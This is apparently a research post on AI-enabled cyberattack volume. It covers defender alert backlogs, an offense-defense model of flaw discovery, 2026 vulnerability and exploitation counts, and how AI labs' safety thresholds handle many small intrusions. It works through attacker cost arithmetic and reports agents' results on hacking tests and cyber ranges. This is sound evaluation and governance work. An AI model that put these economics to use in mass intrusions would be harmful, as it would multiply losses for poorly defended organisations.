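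If an alert came at the start of a 23-hour intrusion like those in the October campaign, a security team working at 80% of capacity would on average finish investigating about halfway through the intrusion. At 95% of capacity, it would on average finish a day after the attacker did. Overload therefore raises the harm from each successful intrusion even when the victim's software detects it immediately.

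Teams can reduce the damage by investigating the most serious alerts first, if they can tell which ones those are. Automation can help too, and when a team is near full capacity, even a little automation shortens delays considerably. If a model reliably handled a fifth of the alerts, the team with 9.5 a day would be left with 7.6, and the average delay would drop from two days to ten hours.

Mass campaigns are worse than the formula suggests because their victims all need help at once. Suppose an incident-response company can take on ten clients a day and normally gets five. If a campaign brings it 60 more in one day, the last of them waits about six days, and the company needs about twelve days to clear the backlog. Its average load over the year would still be slightly above half its capacity.

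Companies rarely publish how long their alerts wait, so the evidence on real loads in 2026 is mostly indirect. Response firms were reportedly becoming overwhelmed in October. The best-documented queue is for software flaws, where people also have to check reports and write fixes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) covers a forecast by FIRST, an association of response teams, for CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of flaws. FIRST regards people as the bottleneck and says a dip in published flaws often means that staff are ill or on holiday.

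False reports take up the same scarce time as real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, checked 34 reports from Anthropic's search for flaws and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Stenberg had already ended curl's rewards for bug reports in January because AI-generated reports were swamping the team.

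### What happens when both sides invest more

Defenders can also run agents in parallel, so it matters which side gains when both run more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides invest more, this often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their models concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. A share D/N of the attacker's discoveries is then already known to the defender, which leaves:

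Expected zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker has on average nine zero-days, which are flaws the defender hasn't found. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine, and once both have found every flaw, the attacker has none. When both sides have found few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so the attacker can use those the defender missed. But the number of flaws is limited, so a defender who keeps looking eventually misses few. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this defensive saturation.

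In the model, automated searches for flaws have an ambiguous short-run effect. More searching helps attackers at first, but it may also help defenders if both sides' tools find the same flaws. That could well happen if both sides use copies of the same few AI models. In the long run, defenders' advantage depends on finding flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern: (1) attackers can exploit gaps when investment is low, (2) defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, (3) an attack fails at any point the defender fully covers, and (4) the attacker achieves little overall if every individual attack fails. The third condition is doubtful for parallel agents. In the model, a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. In reality, someone must also write a fix and thousands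 of organisations must install it, and an agent can try all of them and exploit the flaw in those that haven't.

A small extension of their model shows how much this matters. Let u be the share of known flaws that a typical organisation has actually fixed. The number of flaws the attacker can use there is then:

Usable flaws = A × (1 − u × D/N)

If both sides find all 100 flaws, the attacker can still use 10 of them when u is 90%, and 50 when u is 50%. When u is 50% or less, the number of usable flaws keeps rising until both sides have found everything, so more searching never starts to favour the defender. More searching may also lower u, because the same people have to install more fixes.

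### Flaws, attacks and fixes in 2026

People have searched for software flaws far more intensively in 2026 than ever before. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI discovery on attacks has so far been "real but modest", and the share has indeed fallen from 2.7% in late 2023. But if the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, attackers use twice as many. Clubic reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives a total of 884 for the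 whole of 2025.

Much of this growth seems to be recent. Garrity counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. If the later total is comparable, the rate since July has been roughly 190 a month. CISA's separate list had shown no rise by July, according to *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (Business Standard, 2026). In October, Hinton reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) that additions to that list had risen 37% over a year, while published flaws had risen 105%.

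Google's researchers also count more exploited flaws, an average of 18 a month in 2026 compared with 10.5 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that most of the growth probably came from flaws that were already public. This is when u matters most, because defenders knew about the flaws and many hadn't fixed them yet. These counts don't measure attack volume directly, because a single exploited flaw may lead to one intrusion or, as with PaperCut, to 440.

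Some large software makers are keeping up well. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one Chrome update in July. Mozilla found and fixed 271 with Anthropic's models for a single Firefox release. Browser makers can search their own code, write the fixes and send them to users automatically, so u is probably high.

Fixes for open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers, are much slower. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records, 15 of them new since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, considers VulnCheck's criticism partly justified but notes that the records leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in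 their own software. Anthropic also has a backlog, and in October it had manually checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

Once a fix exists, organisations still have to install it. Microsoft's monthly releases covered about 100 flaws on average before June and 1,415 in October. FIRST argued in June that the urgent part of this work was staying flat because attackers use so few flaws. VulnCheck's later figures weaken that argument, although 1,363 flaws across all the world's software are still far easier to manage than 100,000.

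Installing every fix at once would also be risky. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) advises companies to test fixes on less important systems first. It also describes a November outage that affected about 80% of Microsoft 365 customers. Microsoft traced the outage to a bug introduced by a July update, which caused no trouble until the system was under heavier load than in testing.

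Talos expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts. But AI is also writing new code. Some of it goes into short-lived applications whose flaws are never listed in a public catalogue, so defenders may not know there is anything to fix.

Adkins and colleagues suggest that organisations could eventually use agents to find and repair flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker to fix them. This would raise u directly, but they call the idea speculative, and it is unclear who would be liable if an organisation's own fix broke something.

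It would be most useful for products that no longer get fixes. In 2026 VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigeration, and one of its decoys recorded the first attempted attack an hour and forty minutes after the flaws appeared in the US government's database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March, so supermarkets can only take the device off the open internet and plan to replace it.

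## How to write attack volume into a capability assessment

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds refer to an amount of harm, such as $1 billion. Whether many small intrusions can reach that amount depends on which losses assessors add together.

### Harm per incident and harm per year

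If agents break into 10,000 companies in a year and each company loses $100,000, the total loss meets a threshold of $1 billion a year, but each intrusion falls far below a threshold of $1 billion per incident.

An incident can include more than one intrusion, though. The PaperCut campaign had one attacker, one vulnerable product and at least 440 intrusions, and most people would probably call it a single incident. If twenty criminals separately used the same model against 10,000 companies with different weaknesses, the attacks would be much harder to call one incident. A per-incident threshold therefore works worst for the kind of attack where agents add most, since an ordinary script can already exploit a flaw that thousands of organisations share.

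The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, California's law SB 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Framework or law | Operative words | Does volume count? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | Yes for the High level, no for Critical |
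| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | "arising from a single incident" | Partly |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | "arising from a single incident" | Only if a whole campaign is one incident |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | "attack scaling" | Yes, with no set amount |
| Anthropic, May 2025 version | "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Hardly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | In principle |

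The Preparedness Framework addresses volume most clearly. A model reaches the High level if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI names a larger volume of existing cyberattacks as the risk. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage must come from one incident, one year or a longer period.

The next level, Critical, does not depend on volume. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. So if a model is already rated High, a successor that makes intrusions ten times cheaper keeps that rating unless it is also much better at attacking hardened systems.

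OpenAI has already given several generations of models the same cybersecurity rating. Irregular writes that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High, and that the rating was a precaution. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6-Sol High as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model rated Critical, and explained the Critical threshold in terms of how well protected the target systems are and how little guidance the model needs.

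This wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that the company was still using the Critical level in November.

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The definition leaves room for other severe harms, but the tiers for cyber offence give little weight to volume by itself. Coordinated campaigns against multiple organisations are an example for Tier 1, the lowest. The example for Tier 2 combines a greater volume of existing attacks with "technical novelty". A model that helped criminals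 attack 10,000 companies with familiar methods might therefore stay in Tier 1, although the general description of Tier 2 refers to removing bottlenecks to scaling, which suggests that the model belongs in Tier 2.

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't define "single incident," so a regulator or court would have to decide whether a campaign against a thousand firms counts as one. The law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. People approved several steps for each target in the 2025 espionage campaign, so a campaign run that way might not be covered, however much damage it did.

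Under the EU code, developers should consider the risk of "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". The code lists attack scaling as one way a model can raise that risk, but the word "sophisticated" could exclude a mass of simple break-ins. The code also lets each developer set its own risk tiers, so in practice the developer decides how much volume matters.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, since revised, set no formal threshold for cyberattacks and listed them as a capability the company was still investigating. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, much like the October 2026 campaign. The 2025 version instead refers to help with "high impact cyber attacks". It also mentions expected harm, which can be added up over many attacks, but small intrusions are excluded if each attack has to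 be high-impact by itself.

### When ordinary attacks already exceed the threshold

An annual threshold has the opposite problem, because ordinary cyberattacks may exceed it before anybody releases a new model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* raised its planned threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a test of its survey on six experts, because estimates of current damage from some risks were already above $10 billion. The new threshold was also closer to the usual figure in research on global catastrophes.

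One participant thought even that was too low, because attacks involving AI already far exceed $20 billion a year in that participant's view. The $20 billion figure looks like $100 billion spread over the survey's five-year period. The same objection appears in a comment about AI-enabled scams. Neither comment is a finding of the whole panel.

Most of the panel probably didn't interpret the scale this way. If ordinary attacks were enough, the probability of catastrophic harm within five years would be close to 100%, but the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks together was 21%. They may have pictured one enormous event, counted only the harm that AI adds, or doubted that current losses are so high. An average of answers to such different questions is hard to interpret.

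Raising a threshold above current losses doesn't solve the problem, since it can hide large increases. It is better to compare the expected losses with and without the model:

Added annual harm = expected annual loss with the model − expected annual loss without it

Suppose cyberattacks already cost $200 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 1%, or $2 billion. That increase would cross a threshold of $1 billion in added harm. It would not cross a threshold for total annual losses set at $1 billion, which losses already exceed, or at $300 billion, which they would still not reach.

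OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already uses part of this approach. To qualify for close tracking, a risk must be "net new", meaning that attackers could not produce the outcome at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. Another criterion fits attack volume less well. It requires that the harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, but losses from many small intrusions can build up over a year, and most victims can repair their systems.

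### Working backwards from $1 billion

An assessor can start from a harm threshold and calculate what an attacker would need to reach it. If the average successful intrusion causes $100,000 in losses, reaching $1 billion takes 10,000 successes, or 125,000 attempts at a success rate of 8%. If tokens cost $4 per attempt, about what they cost in the October campaign, the attacker would spend $500,000 on them.

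For total harm H, cost per attempt c, success rate p and average loss per success L:

Token cost = H × c/(p × L)

The table makes each assumption ten times worse for the attacker, first separately and then together.

| Assumption changed | Successes | Attempts | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 125,000 | $0.5 million |
| Average loss of $10,000 | 100,000 | 1.25 million | $5 million |
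| Success rate of 0.8% | 10,000 | 1.25 million | $5 million |
| $40 per attempt | 10,000 | 125,000 | $5 million |
| All three | 100,000 | 12.5 million | $500 million |

Token cost is not the binding limit under the original assumptions, or even if any one of them is wrong by a factor of ten, in which case attackers would pay half a cent for each dollar of harm. Tokens become a serious obstacle only if all three assumptions are wrong by that much, because the cost would then reach $500 million, which few criminals could spend or hope to earn back.

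The average loss is the least certain of the three. The $100,000 figure is close to the average in Murray and colleagues' ransomware example, where the attackers chose vulnerable companies and knew how to extort them. In the PaperCut campaign, the average was about $22,000 per intrusion if only the deep compromises led to losses, at $0.8 million each. At that average, causing $1 billion in losses takes about 46,000 successes, 570,000 attempts and $2.3 million in tokens.

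The choice of threshold matters even more. Under the original assumptions, reaching the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold would take a million successes, 12.5 million attempts and $50 million in tokens. An attacker might have more trouble finding enough targets than raising the money.

One person starting 52 attempts a day, as the October hacker did, would need about six and a half years to make 125,000, so seven such people could finish within a year. Causing the losses could take far more work. If each of the 10,000 successes needed eight hours of a person's time, the total would be 80,000 hours, or more than 40 people working full-time for a year.

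The calculation also assumes that the success rate stays at 8%. Suppose it halves after every 25,000 attempts because the attacker breaches the easiest targets first. The first 25,000 attempts produce 2,000 successes, the next 25,000 produce 1,000, then 500, and the total never reaches 4,000. At $100,000 of harm per success, the total harm stays below $400 million however much the attacker spends.

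### What existing tests measure

A capability assessment could replace these assumptions with five measurements:

1. the success rate on targets that nobody selected for being vulnerable
2. the cost per success, with failures counted
3. the minutes of human work per intrusion
4. performance against defenders who respond
5. the decline in success as easy targets run out

Existing tests cover cost best. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, reuses a set of hacking challenges from an earlier RAND study. Participants in that study had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, but even those with technical skills almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20 for the whole set.

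The instructions required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck. This suggests that an intrusion can take very little human time, although an assessment would need an actual figure in minutes. The low cost is harder to apply to real attacks because every challenge had a solution.

One model in the RAND tests also saved time and money by using what a different model had left behind on the target. Testers should therefore reset targets between runs, or the measured cost of later runs will be too low. In real attacks, too, an organisation that has only partly cleaned up after an intrusion may be cheaper to break into again.

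In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how far agents get on a fixed token budget. It built two practice networks, called cyber ranges, and tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range requires 32 steps to attack a corporate network. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

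The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps but less than half of the work, since those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. No run finished, so the test gives no cost per complete success. Agents did much worse on the second range, an industrial control system, where the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

These results also help show when an attacker should prefer many short attempts to one long one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so an agent that completes ten steps on the small budget might complete about 16 on the large one. If the data the attacker wants is at step 8, splitting the large budget into ten short attempts could reach it in ten organisations instead of one. Ten short attempts would all stop too early to reach data at step 14, but one long attempt might succeed.

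Later models have made some of these tests too easy. Sperisen and colleagues point to UK AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that agents may soon master ranges with no active defenders. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, solved each of the 11 scenarios in one of Irregular's tests at least once, while Astra solved eight.

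Solving a scenario at least once shows that a model has an ability, but not how often an attacker would succeed. A model that succeeds in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten runs. To estimate attack volume, an assessor needs the success rate per run, which is 20% in this example.

Comparing results on ordinary and hardened targets comes closest to testing for declining success. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48% on ExploitGym, a test of building working attacks, and 37% on its hardened version, a drop of about a quarter. In another test, the model failed against every fully hardened target. That result matters for a Critical rating but much less for attack volume, because an attacker with thousands of possible targets can skip the hardest ones.

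A better test of volume would use copies of ordinary companies' systems, including many with no weakness that the agent can find. A hundred such targets would be enough for a first estimate. If the agent broke into eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 4% to 15%. In the $1 billion calculation, that means roughly 67,000 to 250,000 attempts and at most about $1 million in tokens, so the conclusion about token cost is the same at either end of the range.

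Defenders in the test should be able to detect an attack, shut it down and warn the next target. If the testers present the targets in random order, a falling success rate would suggest the warnings are working. They could then repeat the test without warnings and let the agent choose the order. A decline in that version would suggest the agent had taken the easiest targets first. Such tests cost much more to build, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge, and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

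With these measurements, a framework could, for example, set a threshold at the point where ten people without special skills could use the model and $1 million to cause $1 billion in added losses within a year, counted across all victims. The threshold specifies the number of people and the budget because almost any useful model would cross it if attackers had unlimited resources.

At $4 per attempt and an 8% success rate, $1 million buys 20,000 successes, twice the 10,000 that the attackers need at $100,000 each. But ten people who each work 1,800 hours a year have only 18,000 hours, so they can reach 10,000 successes in a year only if each success takes at most 108 minutes of human work, including time spent on failures. An assessor who measured only token costs would miss this limit.

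### Whether volume needs its own criterion

One objection is that nobody can reliably attribute a year's losses to one model. The PaperCut attacker combined OpenAI's Codex tool, a DeepSeek model and an ordinary program, and a different model might have worked as well. Losses also depend on criminals and defenders whom the developer doesn't control.

This is a good reason not to base a threshold on recorded losses, but a capability assessment can compare models in the same test. Suppose attackers already have a model that succeeds 8% of the time, and a new one at the same price succeeds 12% of the time. In 125,000 attempts, the new model produces 15,000 successes instead of 10,000. If each success causes $100,000 in harm, attacks using the new model cause $1.5 billion in total, which is $500 million more than the old model would have caused.

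When an assessment measures the harm a model adds beyond the best current alternative, ten companies releasing equally capable models can each argue that theirs adds none, because attackers could use one of the other nine. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year, as OpenAI does with 2021, prevents this. But after a few years almost every new model will look dangerous by that standard, including many that make little difference. Reporting the added harm against both baselines would at least show where the results differ.

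A second objection is that general capability may already predict attack volume. Newer models did better in UK AISI's tests with the same token budget, and a model that can break into hardened systems can presumably break into weak ones. If general capability does predict volume, a separate criterion for volume would add work for testers but change few ratings.

An assessment based on general capability leaves out price. If a leading model succeeds in 20% of attempts at $40 each, each success costs $200. A weaker model that succeeds in 8% of attempts at $4 each costs $50 per success. The weaker model would look safer in a test of difficult attacks but could produce four times as many intrusions for the same money. This is a realistic concern because the October campaign apparently used a cheap model.

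Evidence about attackers gives some support to measuring more than technical difficulty. Guru and colleagues scored the risk of 832 banned accounts and found that technical sophistication correlated at only 0.28 with the other parts of the score, while the number of techniques an account used correlated at 0.27 with the score itself. Each measure therefore accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Removing sophistication from the score left the six highest-risk accounts in the same order.

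Using a model to move through a victim's network was a better sign of high risk. Accounts that did this scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group. A volume test should therefore record both how often an agent breaks in and how often it then gains wider control.

These findings don't show that volume itself predicts harm, since the score partly reflects potential harm and the number of techniques is not the number of victims. All the accounts had already met Anthropic's standard for a ban, and leaving out harmless users may weaken the correlations. The study is a reason not to rely on sophistication or breadth of technique alone, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give volume.

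Providers could skip the volume test and watch for mass attacks after release. This is reasonable for a model that runs only on the provider's servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded, so it has to estimate attack volume before release if the estimate is to affect whether it releases the model.
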